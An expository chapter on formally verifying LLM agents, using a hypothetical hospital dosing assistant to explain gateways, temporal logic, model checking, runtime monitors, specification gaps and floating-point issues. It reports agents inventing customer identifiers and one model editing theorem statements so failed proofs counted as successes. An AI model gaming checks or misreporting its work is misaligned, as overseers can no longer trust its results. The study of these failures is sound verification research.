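A contract requires every component to guarantee something, but nobody can prove much about what a large language model will write. Engineers therefore assume that the model may output any text, and they prove properties of the ordinary program that reads the text and acts on it.

### A component that may output anything

The dosing assistant's planner produces only text. Suppose a small program, the gateway, reads the text and handles it in one of three ways:

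1. If the text is a request to read a patient's record, the gateway checks that a member of staff has logged in, then either sends the planner the record or refuses.
2. If the text is an order for a dose, the gateway passes it to the checker.
3. If the text is anything else, the gateway ignores it.

The gateway has only three branches, no matter how many different texts the planner can write. Only the first branch ever sends the planner a record, so engineers can prove that the planner never receives a record without a login by examining that branch. The proof stays valid even if the hospital switches to a different language model or an attacker hides instructions in a document that the planner reads.

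A model checker can represent the planner as a free choice. On each of its turns, the planner may make any request the gateway recognises, or none. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes a tool named AgentVerify that places a language model inside a state machine in this way.

The gateway has to be the only route to the records. If the planner can also run code on a computer that stores the database password, a proof about the gateway does not cover what that code does. The assumption about the planner is deliberately pessimistic, so a verifier might report a run in which the planner orders the same dose forty times in a row. The designers then have to either make the gateway block repeated orders or assume that the planner never does this, which they can't prove.

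### "No access without authentication"

Most rules for such a gateway concern the order of events, so engineers often write them in temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues give this formula for the rule that an agent must not access data without authentication:

G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access)

Here auth is true at any step where the agent is authenticated, and access is true at any step where it accesses data. The symbol ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then", so the part in brackets means "if the agent is not authenticated, it does not access data". G stands for "globally" and means that this must hold at every step of the run.

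| Step | Event | auth | access | Part in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A doctor opens the assistant | False | False | Holds |
| 2 | The doctor logs in | True | False | Holds |
| 3 | The planner reads the record | True | True | Holds |
| 4 | The login expires | False | False | Holds |
| 5 | The planner reads the record again | False | True | Fails |

This run violates the formula at step 5. Without the G, the formula would apply only to step 1 and the run would satisfy it. The run would also satisfy a looser rule that someone must log in before the first access, so the designers need to decide which rule the hospital wants.

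Two other operators are F, for "eventually", and X, for "at the next step". The formula G(request ⇒ F response) means that every request eventually gets a response. This is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen, whereas the authentication rule is a safety property, which forbids something bad. Engineers can prove safety properties about a planner that may output anything, but most liveness properties fail because the planner may never produce a usable request. The gateway can make this formula hold for any planner by using a timer that sends "no answer available" after a minute, although the response may be useless to the doctor.

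In October 2025, Allegrini and colleagues defined 31 such properties for systems in which one agent divides a task among others. Seventeen apply to a formal model of the main agent, and 14 to a formal model of the life of a subtask. In their example of an automated financial planner, a safety property is that the planner must not invest before another agent has calculated the risk. A liveness property is that every user's request must receive a final response. They derived the models from the Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which lets agents delegate tasks to one another. The contributions they list are the models and the properties, and don't include a check of a running system. A designer who adopts the list therefore still has to model a particular system and check which of the properties it satisfies.

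### Finding a dangerous order of steps

Suppose the hospital adds a second agent, which copies nurses' notes into the patient record. The ordering agent reads the record, finds no allergy, and its program then allows the language model to issue a dose. The notes agent has one step, which is to write down a newly reported allergy to the same drug. The property is

G(issue ⇒ ¬allergy)

where issue is true at the step when a dose goes out, and allergy is true while the record lists an allergy to the drug. Both agents work correctly on their own, and their three steps can occur in three orders:

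| First step | Second step | Third step | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering agent reads "no allergy" | Ordering agent issues the dose | Notes agent writes the allergy | Holds |
| Ordering agent reads "no allergy" | Notes agent writes the allergy | Ordering agent issues the dose | Fails |
| Notes agent writes the allergy | Ordering agent reads "allergy" | Ordering agent refuses | Holds |

A model checker finds the second order by brute force. It starts in the initial state, tries every step that either agent could take next, and repeats this from each new state until it finds a violation or runs out of new states. It explores each state only once, however many orders lead to it. Two agents with ten steps each can run in 184,756 different orders, but if only their positions matter, there are at most 11 × 11 = 121 states, because each agent is always at one of 11 points.

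Reading the record again just before issuing the dose shortens the gap between check and dose but does not close it. The model checker still finds a failure, in which the notes agent writes the allergy after the second reading and before the dose goes out.

A lock closes the gap between reading the record and issuing the dose by blocking other changes to the record, as in the earlier case of the lowered dose limit. The ordering agent's program holds the lock from the reading until it has issued or refused the dose, and the notes agent needs the same lock to write. The language model can't undo this repair or keep the record locked by never replying, because the program takes the lock only after the request arrives. The patient may still be harmed if the nurse reports the allergy a second too late, because the formula concerns only the record.

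Locks can also cause deadlock, in which agents wait for each other forever. Suppose that issuing a dose also requires a lock on the syringe pump. The ordering agent locks the record and then the pump, while a maintenance agent locks the pump and then the record. If each takes its first lock before the other takes its second, neither can proceed. Tests can easily miss this because it occurs only with certain timing. The usual remedy is for all agents to take the locks in the same order.

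### TraceFix

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, a paper from May 2026, automate this cycle of checking and repair for groups of language-model agents. Their system works in five steps:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads a description of the task in English. It lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels through which they may send each other particular messages.
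2. The model writes each agent's steps in PlusCal, a notation similar to ordinary program code. A translator turns this into TLA+, a language that describes a system by its states and the steps between them.
3. The model checker TLC explores every order of steps, normally with at most three messages waiting in any channel.
4. If TLC finds a violation, the language model receives the run that led to it and rewrites the agents' steps. This repeats until TLC finds no violation.
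5. The system copies each agent's steps into that agent's prompt, and the agents start work.

When an agent must choose, such as between approving a draft and asking for changes, TLC tries both options. It checks that the agents never deadlock, that no two hold the same lock, that no agent finishes while holding a lock, and that no message remains unread when all have finished.

Xia and colleagues tested the system on 48 tasks they designed themselves. Opus 4.6 wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt for 30 of them, including only four of the 16 hardest. The other 18 tasks needed between one and four repairs. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 dealt with deadlocks. TLC examined between 30 states and 7.7 million states per task and always finished within a minute.

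In one task, four researchers, a data analyst, a reviewer and an editor write a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps. The analyst supplied figures to each researcher once and then finished. When the reviewer later asked one researcher for a revision, that researcher requested new figures and waited forever. The reviewer therefore kept waiting for the revised section, and the editor kept waiting for the reviewer. Opus 4.6 fixed this by making the analyst stay until every researcher had reported being done.

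To find out whether the protocols help real agents, the researchers ran all 48 tasks in four ways, with and without deliberately injected faults. These are the results for agents that used the model gpt-5-mini, with 432 runs in each row:

| How the agents coordinate | Runs that met every objective | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompts, plus a monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% |
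| Verified protocol in the prompts only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator carries out all lock and message operations | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents only talk in a shared chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

TLC does not check for livelocks, in which agents keep acting but make no progress. It had shown that the protocols contain no deadlocks, yet some monitored runs deadlocked. The monitor rejects any message or lock that the protocol doesn't list, but it doesn't enforce the order of steps, which is specified only in the prompts. Unlike the gateway's proof, this proof therefore assumes that each language model follows its instructions, and the models sometimes didn't.

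The mediator produced the fewest deadlocks, but fewer than half of its runs met every objective. Xia and colleagues explain that the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

The clearest evidence for the value of model checking comes from a smaller experiment on 15 tasks, which kept the monitor and changed only the protocol. Deadlock or livelock ended 31.1% of runs with protocols that TLC had rejected, compared with 14.1% of runs with the repaired protocols. Average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was largest in runs with injected faults. One rejected protocol let a developer hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and let the testing agent do the reverse. Without faults, both versions completed everything. With two faults, the repaired version still completed everything, but the rejected one averaged 70.8% completion, although over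 only three runs.

The proofs also depend on the limit on waiting messages. The researchers repeated the check on five hard tasks with limits of three, five and seven. Four passed at every limit, but the fifth ran out of time at all three, even when allowed five minutes instead of one, so its original pass presumably relied on a lower limit. The researchers warn that when TLC runs out of time, Opus 4.6 may "repair" a protocol by removing retries or branches that the task needs. TLC then verifies a simpler protocol than the one the user asked for.

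### Before, during and after a run

TraceFix checks a protocol before the agents start and monitors the agents while they work. Dantas and colleagues classify studies by when they check. Of the 38 studies they reviewed, 15 check before execution, eight during it and six afterwards. This classification does not apply to the other nine.

A check before execution can reject a plan before anything irreversible happens. AgentProof turns an agent workflow into a graph of possible steps and tests it against rules. In a study of 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27% and a violation of a rule about human approval in 55%. Checking graphs of up to 5,000 nodes took less than a second. But this kind of check needs the whole plan in advance, and many agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one.

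A runtime monitor checks each action just before it happens. AgentSpec, which applies rules written by the designers, prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions in its developers' tests and took milliseconds per rule. A runtime monitor can take into account what the agent has already done, but not what it will do next. For example, a planner might stop a patient's blood-thinning tablets so that injections can replace them. The monitor allows this, then blocks the injection because the dose is over the limit. Both decisions follow the rules, but together they leave the patient without either treatment.

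Some monitors reduce this problem by doing more than refusing. Agent-C restricts the language model while it is generating a request, so that it can produce only requests the rules permit. According to Dantas and colleagues, this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. ProbGuard uses past runs to learn how likely an agent is to reach an unsafe state soon. In driving simulations, it warned of violations up to 15.84 seconds in advance, without false alarms.

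A check after execution can't prevent harm, but it covers the whole run, including how it ended. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies formal rules to recordings from two security benchmarks, about 36,700 runs from AgentDojo and 483 attack sequences from STAC. It argues that rules about an agent's history can be enforced only if the recordings show where each piece of data came from. If a hospital's log contains a patient number but not its source, no analysis of the log can determine whether a doctor typed the number or the planner made it up.

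### Blocking unsafe actions does not complete the task

Dantas and colleagues report that in one study, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left under 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. They call this the most consequential finding from a single study in their review. Although these figures, the best known in this field, suggest that monitors greatly reduce task success, the study supports a narrower conclusion.

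*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small language models on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, in which an agent changes bookings or orders for a simulated customer. The agent had to confirm the customer's identity, get consent for irreversible changes, and use only identifiers it had been given. The agent acted freely in the basic version, while in the strictest version a verifier that knew the rules checked each action and could reject it up to three times.

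| Model and tasks | Correct, no verifier | Correct and safe, no verifier | Correct, with verifier | Correct and safe, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier did not cause the low figures. Almost no tasks were both safe and correct without it, and adding it never lowered that share. The models completed fewer than three in ten tasks even when safety was disregarded. Sah and colleagues caution that much larger models may behave differently.

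The 94% is the highest rate they found, for GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks. It is hard to reconcile with their audit, in which 93.7% of that model's retail runs contained invented or unsupported data, but the two figures probably count different things. The verifier is the same language model with a different prompt, and the researchers note that it struggles to tell whether an identifier came from a real source. After three rejections the program carries out the last proposal anyway, so the verifier isn't a strict barrier, although this happened in only 28 runs. A proof about a gateway would not apply to such a verifier, because its decisions are the output of a language model.

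One retail customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the system accepted this, and the agent completed the task. This run had no verifier, so the cause can't have been a monitor blocking the proper route, which is why Dantas and colleagues suggest agents invent identifiers.

The study does show that rejections seldom lead to a safe result. In nearly 85% of cases, the agent failed to find an acceptable alternative and repeated itself or stalled. The versions with a verifier also needed more computation, since they processed between 2.0 and 2.8 times as much text.

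Whether enforcement reduces the number of completed tasks depends on its design. TraceFix's mediator completed far fewer tasks than its monitor, but Agent-C improved task completion. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports another improvement from using short programs that check a request's details against the database before it is carried out. Without such a check, an agent can make an unnoticed forbidden change that makes the task impossible to complete. Blocking that change keeps the database intact, so the agent can still succeed.

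### How strong is the evidence?

Dantas and colleagues rate the field's nine main claims using GRADE, a scale from medical research. They rate none as High, two as Moderate, and seven as Very Low, which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one.

The two Moderate claims are that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a large safety benchmark, and that language models write grammatically valid temporal-logic formulas over 90% of the time, though these may not express the intended rules. The Very Low claims include those about AgentProof's speed, ProbGuard's early warnings, and perfect compliance with temporal-logic rules in restricted settings. Most of the seven rest on a single study, and all come from narrow tests. A proof that a gateway enforces a formula doesn't depend on these grades, but any claim about how much safer the gateway makes an agent in practice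 does.

The grades are fairly generous because the reviewers started each claim at High and lowered it for specific weaknesses, whereas GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low. Readers who prefer the stricter rule would lower the two Moderate claims to Low. The reviewers also graded the claim that enforcement reduces the share of tasks completed safely, but Sah and colleagues' results do not show this.

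The choice of studies has weaknesses too. One person selected all 38. When three of the authors later screened the results of a repeated search, they agreed on 11 relevant studies that the review had missed and judged three of the included ones to be outside its scope.

### Permitted actions with the wrong content

The run with "John Doe" also shows that a proof about permissions does not guarantee that the customer's identity was checked. If auth means that the customer lookup succeeded, the run satisfies G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access) even though nobody had confirmed who the customer was, because the lookup succeeded before the agent opened the account.

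Sah and colleagues propose a program that rejects any identifier the agent didn't obtain earlier in the session. To stop this run, the program would also have to check that the name and postcode came from the customer's messages. Engineers could prove that such a program works whatever the language model writes, because the program only compares text. It would show where a value came from, but not whether the agent used it sensibly.

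Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found a similar gap in a type of auction where bidders provably do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them. Over 30 trials each, one language model bid this way every time and another only once. The theorem establishes which bid is best, but it does not guarantee that a language model will make that bid.

The dosing assistant can also satisfy every formula in this section and still order a drug for the wrong patient. Suppose two patients are called Martin, and the planner orders 4 mg of a sedative for the wrong one. A doctor has logged in, the record lists no allergy, the dose is under the 5 mg limit, and the program holds the right locks. The designers could prevent this error by making the gateway check the patient number and drug against a signed prescription.

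When the planner's job is to choose the dose, the gateway has no correct answer to compare it with, so a proof about the gateway can't show that the dose is right. If a patient needs 1 mg and the planner orders 5 mg, the order passes as long as 5 mg is within the limit. The proof guarantees that no order exceeds the limit, but only tests or a doctor's review can show how often the planner chooses a suitable dose within it.

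## Does the formal specification say what the claim says?

The designers of the dosing assistant told the hospital that it was "robust to poor label images", but a proof that no order exceeds the patient's limit doesn't establish that. The specification gap is the difference between what people mean by a claim and what its formal statement means, and a proof checker can't detect it.

### Four ways to prove something else

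A specification is vacuous if it holds only because its condition never comes true. Here is one for the assistant:

G(scanned ⇒ v × c ≤ L)

Suppose the formula requires that, at every step, if a pharmacist has scanned the vial's barcode, the volume times the true concentration is within the limit. On a ward without a scanner, no vial is ever scanned, so even an assistant that orders 50 mg for everyone satisfies the formula. Contradictory assumptions cause the same problem more broadly. If the environment assumption E requires both that every vial holds 10 mg/ml and that some vial holds 1 mg/ml, no environment satisfies E, and a prover can derive any property from it.

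A specification can also be true and informative but too weak. Designers who claim that the assistant never overdoses a patient might prove, for every order i with dose dᵢ,

dᵢ ≤ L

A specification that limits each order to 5 mg rules out a single order of 50 mg but permits ten orders of 5 mg within an hour, because it does not limit their sum.

Designers often prove a property of a convenient proxy for what they care about. For "robust to fog on the lens", they might prove local robustness with a radius of two brightness steps:

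‖x − x₀‖ ≤ 2/255 ⇒ reader(x) = reader(x₀)

Fog blends every colour value with white, so a value x becomes (1 − t)x + t, where t is the density of the fog. Black print has the value 0, which changes to t. The proof therefore covers fog only up to a density of 2/255, or less than 1%. Fog of 10% moves black print by about 25 steps. Enlarging the radius to match would demand too much of the network, as it did for a shifted camera, so a better formula varies only the fog:

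for every t from 0 to 0.3, reader((1 − t)x₀ + t) = reader(x₀)

This is also easier to verify, because it has one variable instead of three million. It is a closer proxy but still an imperfect one, because real condensation is uneven and blurs the letters, and glare whitens only one patch of the label.

Finally, a formula can use a word that nothing in the model defines:

G(issue ⇒ ¬harmful)

The model of the assistant represents volumes, concentrations and limits, but not harm. A proof assistant lets the designers declare "harmful" without defining it and add an axiom that the checker approves only harmless orders. The theorem then follows in one step and establishes nothing beyond the axiom. If they define "harmful" as "above the limit", they have only proved again that orders stay within the dose limit. The theorem does not rule out a sedative dose that is within the limit but dangerous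 for a patient who already takes an opioid. If they use a language model to classify orders as harmful or harmless, they can prove only that the assistant never issues an order the classifier has flagged.

### How well do language models translate requirements?

Few hospital staff can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried using language models to translate requirements from English. Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Their evidence is *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct.

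PDDL describes a task in two files. The domain file lists the possible actions, with their conditions and effects, and the problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A planner then searches for actions that lead from the start to the goal. If the problem file leaves out part of the goal, the planner may return a plan that is valid for the files but doesn't achieve the full goal.

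In the benchmark, the model is given a domain file and an English description, and must write the problem file. The researchers used templates to generate the 145,918 descriptions, which cover stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Some descriptions state each fact explicitly, while others summarise, for instance by giving the goal as all the blocks in one tower.

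Judging the answers is difficult because many different files can describe the same task. With three blocks, a goal that puts b1 on b2 and b2 on b3 also requires b3 to be on the table, whether or not the file lists that fact. Zuo and colleagues' program therefore adds every fact the goal implies, turns both files into graphs, pairs up their objects, and checks whether the graphs match. Without any examples, GPT-4o wrote files with valid syntax in 96.1% of cases and files that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but it described the right task in only 24.8%.

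The higher percentage, 34.2%, is for Gemma 2 27B after the researchers had trained it on the task. Without such training, the Gemma models scored below GPT-4o, so the two percentages don't give a range for language models in general. Many of the errors came from models giving types to objects, as PDDL files for other domains often do, although the blocks and balls domains have no types. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored types.

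The test also left out safety requirements and included only starting states and goals. *PDDLCoder* (2026) points out that the benchmark uses fixed domains, so the model never has to describe what an action does. We can therefore only guess from these figures how often a model would mistranslate a hospital's safety rules.

The figures are out of date. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, repeated the test on about 60 of the benchmark's problems with newer models. They gave each model one worked example and up to three attempts, with feedback from a parser, a planner and a language-model critic. They also tried PDDL 2.1, which adds numbers and durations.

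| Model | Planetarium: right task | PDDL 2.1: passes all automatic checks | PDDL 2.1: matches the reference file |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.7% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 96.7% | 13.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 21.7% |

Newer models have largely solved the simplest version of the problem, but the sample is small, and 60 correct answers out of 60 are still compatible with a 5% error rate. The tasks are also small, since Rosa and colleagues' classical test problems of this kind contain about 18 facts on average, while about 80% of the problems in the full benchmark contain more than 40.

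The last column counts any file that differs from the reference by more than the names of its objects, so it may overstate the number of errors. On the Planetarium problems, without a worked example, Opus 4.7 described the right task every time but matched the reference file in only 76.7% of cases. No program yet compares the meaning of PDDL 2.1 files, so nobody knows how many of the mismatches are errors. This gap matters for a dosing assistant, which depends on the quantities and times that PDDL 2.1 adds.

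In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) used less artificial language, having six models translate goals that video game testers had written informally. Every model translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. Even 96% is low for a long list of requirements, because if errors are independent, the chance of translating 50 requirements without a mistake is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%. For temporal logic, Dantas and colleagues found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains.

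### When AI systems write the proofs

Until recently, the difficulty of producing proofs mattered more than whether the specification matched the claim. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave language models 189 programming problems in Lean. With one attempt at each, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of them, an adequate specification for 52.3%, and a proof for only 4.9%. A specification was adequate if, when compared with a reference, it neither accepted wrong outputs nor rejected right ones.

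Models' success at writing verified programs depends heavily on the language. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 82% in Dafny, which passes most of the proof to an automatic solver. On the narrower task of verifying existing Dafny programs, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year.

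*CLEVER* (2025) tests the whole process on 161 small problems. The model reads a description in English, writes a specification, and proves it equivalent to a hidden, human-written reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that it satisfies the reference. In the original evaluation, no system completed more than one problem. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, tried again with coding agents based on Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best result was 59.

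Most of the remaining failures came from defects in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and the benchmark's creators accepted all of these findings. On the 78 problems with a sound reference and no other defect, GPT-5.4 proved 72 programs correct and Opus 4.6 proved 70. For small functions, current systems can usually supply the proof, and the specification has become the weaker part. About half of the reference specifications had errors, even though they covered short, self-contained functions and were written for publication. A hospital's dosing rules would be longer and less tidy, and so probably harder to specify correctly.

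In 48 of the 80 cases, the mistake was in how the writer had used Lean. Three of the recurring errors look like this when applied to dosing rules, where d is the dose in whole milligrams:

| Intended rule | Formula as written | Problem | References with this kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the patient is a child, the dose is at most 2 mg | child ∧ d ≤ 2 | Requires every patient to be a child | 15 |
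| The assistant logs every order, and a child's dose is at most 2 mg | logged ∧ child ⇒ d ≤ 2 | Allows any dose as long as nobody logs the order | 12 |
| The dose is at most L | L − d ≥ 0 | Always true, because Lean's natural numbers stop at zero and 5 − 50 equals 0 | 4 |

The second formula fails because Lean parses it as "if the order is logged and the patient is a child". Most of the other references misstated the task itself, for example by confusing the median of a list with the midpoint between its smallest and largest values.

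Language models make fewer notation mistakes. Over three rounds of prompting, Opus 4.6 wrote an acceptable specification for 159 of the 161 problems. The agent itself judged which were acceptable, although the researchers inspected its reasoning. When it made a mistake, it usually left out a constraint.

### Proofs against the wrong specification

Attempting a proof sometimes reveals that the specification is wrong. This tends to happen when the specification is too strong, because no program satisfies it. While trying to prove programs correct, Opus 4.6 reported a fault in the reference for 44 of the 81 flawed problems (the 80 above and one with a faulty helper definition).

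For 34 other problems, Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved it correct against the flawed reference. These proofs make up about a third of the 104 it completed. The programs may still do what the English description asks, but the proofs don't establish that. Opus 4.6 completed proofs most often when the error weakened the specification, doing so for 13 of 17 such problems, compared with 21 of the other 64. These are documented cases of the failure that worries critics of verification, in which a valid proof is attached to a statement nobody intended.

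Bursuc and colleagues found the same problem on a smaller scale. When they inspected a random sample of the specifications they had translated between languages, a handful had trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition in translation, and others were already missing one in the original.

A system that writes proofs may also change the statement it has to prove. In early runs, Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then had their software restore the original text and prompt the agent to continue. This works only if someone has fixed the specification in advance. If the same agent writes both the specification and the proof, there is no original to restore, and the agent can make the proof easier by weakening the specification.

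### Testing for vacuity

Engineers can test the barcode rule by using a model checker to try to prove G(¬scanned), meaning that no vial is ever scanned. If the proof succeeds, the rule never applies, so a proof of the rule is worthless. To test the assumptions E, they can use a solver to look for an environment that satisfies them. If none exists, the assumptions are contradictory. To check that a program specification can be satisfied, they can write a program that satisfies it.

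The test checks only whether the condition can ever be true. Suppose an engineer's maintenance mode sets "scanned" to true without a scanner. G(¬scanned) then fails, so the rule passes the test even though it never applies to a patient. Counting how often the condition is true in recorded runs from the ward would reveal this. A rule that applies constantly can still be too weak or use the wrong quantity.

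### Deliberately broken systems

A good specification should reject bad systems, so engineers can build some and see what happens. Take the rule that every released order satisfies v × ĉ ≤ L, where ĉ is the concentration that the label reader outputs. The hospital would want a specification of "safe and useful dosing" to reject all four of these assistants:

| Deliberate fault | Does the rule reject it? |
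|---|---|
| The release step skips the checker | Yes |
| The planner splits 50 mg into ten orders of 5 mg | No |
| The reader reports a tenth of the true concentration | No |
| The assistant never releases an order | No |

Each "no" identifies a requirement the designers need to add: a limit on the total dose, a condition on the true concentration, and a rule about when the assistant must respond. The assistant that does nothing is worth including every time because it satisfies every rule that only forbids things.

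This method finds only the gaps that someone thinks to test for. A team that has never considered drug interactions will not deliberately build an assistant that ignores them to test the specification. Software can generate faults automatically, for example by deleting a line or replacing "at most" with "less than", but such small changes rarely resemble a misunderstanding of what the hospital wants.

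### Accepted and rejected cases

People who can't read a formula can usually say whether a particular outcome is right. Ye and colleagues attach example outcomes to every problem in their benchmark, typically five that the specification must accept and 12 that it must reject. One problem is to remove the element at a given position from a list. Counting from zero, removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification must reject [1, 2, 4], which is too short; [2, 2, 4, 5], which changes an earlier element; and [1, 2, 4, 4], which changes a later one. Each wrong answer tests a different clause. A specification that required only the right length would accept the last two.

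For the assistant, a pharmacist could sort cases into "allowed" and "not allowed" without seeing the formulas. If the limit is 5 mg, an order for 5 mg is allowed and an order for 6 mg is not. This exercise helps expose undefined predicates, because nobody can compute whether an order is "harmful" until someone defines the term.

Test cases cover only the situations someone writes down, and if the same person writes the formula and the cases, one misunderstanding can affect both. Automated testing can try many more inputs but still misses a lot. According to Sosso and colleagues, Feng and colleagues used automated testing on the same benchmark's specifications in 2026 and flagged 18 of the 161 problems as defective.

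Asking a language model to read the specification is quicker, but it may not help much. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic accepted three of seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of 17 faithful ones. The agents in Sosso and colleagues' audit did far better, probably because they were stronger models and had to back each objection with an argument or counterexample.

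### A second formalisation

The audit found so many errors because the agents wrote their own specifications from the English descriptions and then tried to prove them equivalent to the references. A hospital can do the same by having two teams of people separately formalise a rule such as "no patient receives more than 5 mg a day". Suppose one team counts doses from midnight to midnight, and the other counts them over any 24 hours. A solver that compares the two formulas could return a case where a patient gets 5 mg at 23:00 and another 5 mg at 01:00, which the first formula allows and the second forbids. The hospital would then learn that its rule was ambiguous, even if each team was sure of its own reading.

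Two formalisations can agree and both be wrong. In three cases, GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5 wrote a specification with the same error as the reference specification. For another problem, a proof of equivalence succeeded because both specifications used the same faulty helper definition. Two teams that share a library of definitions, a textbook or a language model are less independent than they appear.

The comparison itself can also be vacuous. Write P(f, x) if program f behaves acceptably on input x according to one specification, and Q(f, x) for the other. The benchmark counts the two as equivalent if, for every program f,

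(P(f, x) for every x) ⇔ (Q(f, x) for every x)

Suppose both specifications mistakenly require that a patient whose limit is zero receive a dose that is both positive and within the limit. No program can satisfy either specification, so both sides of the equivalence are false for every f, and the equivalence holds. It would hold even if one specification allowed other patients 5 mg and the other allowed them 50 mg. Opus 4.6 proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing P and Q separately for each input, or requiring a program that satisfies each specification.

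Two specifications can differ even when both are sound readings of the same claim. For 13 problems, the reference and the agents' reading were both sound but not equivalent. Most such differences concerned edge cases, such as empty lists or invalid inputs. Asking Opus 4.6 to write out every admissible reading hardly helped, since only 15 of its 290 attempts matched the reference. If one team counts a request for a new photograph as a success and the other counts it as a failure, no proof can settle which of them has formalised "robust to poor label images". The designers have to say which they meant, preferably before the hospital relies on the claim.

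## Does the deployed system match the model that was verified?

In exact arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1. A computer that works from left to right gets 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, the 32-bit format in which neural networks commonly run. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only every second whole number. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 falls halfway between two of these numbers. The computer rounds it down to 2²⁴, and subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0.

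Most neural network verifiers treat a network as if it computed with exact real numbers. The running network rounds at almost every step, so it computes a slightly different function from the one the verifier analysed. This is one form of the implementation gap, the difference between the verified formal model and the system that runs. Because of this gap, a proof can fail to apply to the deployed program even when it expresses the designers' claim perfectly.

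### One network, many functions

The order of the operations matters too. The same sum rearranged as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1 even in single precision. A neuron may add up thousands of products, and the mathematical description of the network doesn't fix their order. An ordinary processor may add them from left to right, while a graphics processor splits the sum among many parallel threads and combines the partial results. The order can depend on the software library, the hardware and how many photographs the program handles at once, and on some machines it varies from run to run. There are over 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time, and they can give different results.

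Rounding can also make a program lose a property that its formula has. The SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. But Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in single precision it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for a slightly larger x. If the dosing assistant used such a function to compute a dose from a child's weight, a proof that heavier children never get a smaller dose would hold for the formula but not for the program. The difference would be too small to harm anyone, but any larger proof that relied on this property would contain a false step.

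Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, set the verification problem for the running network beside the usual one. The usual problem is to prove that the margin m(x) stays positive:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, m(x) > 0

Now let H stand for the hardware, software and settings, and let r(x, H) be the set of all margins that H might compute for x. The problem for the running network is to prove that

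for every x that H can represent with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, and every z in r(x, H), z > 0

The second problem has fewer inputs, because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers. But one input can have several possible outputs, and the proof requires detailed information about H. Neither statement implies the other.

### Soundness for the ideal network does not carry over

Several verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so the resulting interval always contains the exact answer. Szász and colleagues prove that the interval may still not contain the running network's answer. For example, a verifier that does the subtraction first in the opening sum computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0, adds 1, and reports an interval containing only 1. A network that adds the 1 first outputs 0, which lies outside the interval.

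A verifier that follows the network's order of operations avoids this mistake. It can't represent 2²⁴ + 1 in single precision, so it encloses the number between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. After the subtraction, the interval runs from 0 to 2 and contains both answers. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are sound for the running network when the hardware uses a fixed order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the orders that give the lowest and highest outputs. Sorting the numbers by size doesn't always find them, and the researchers suspect, but have not proved, that the search is NP-hard.

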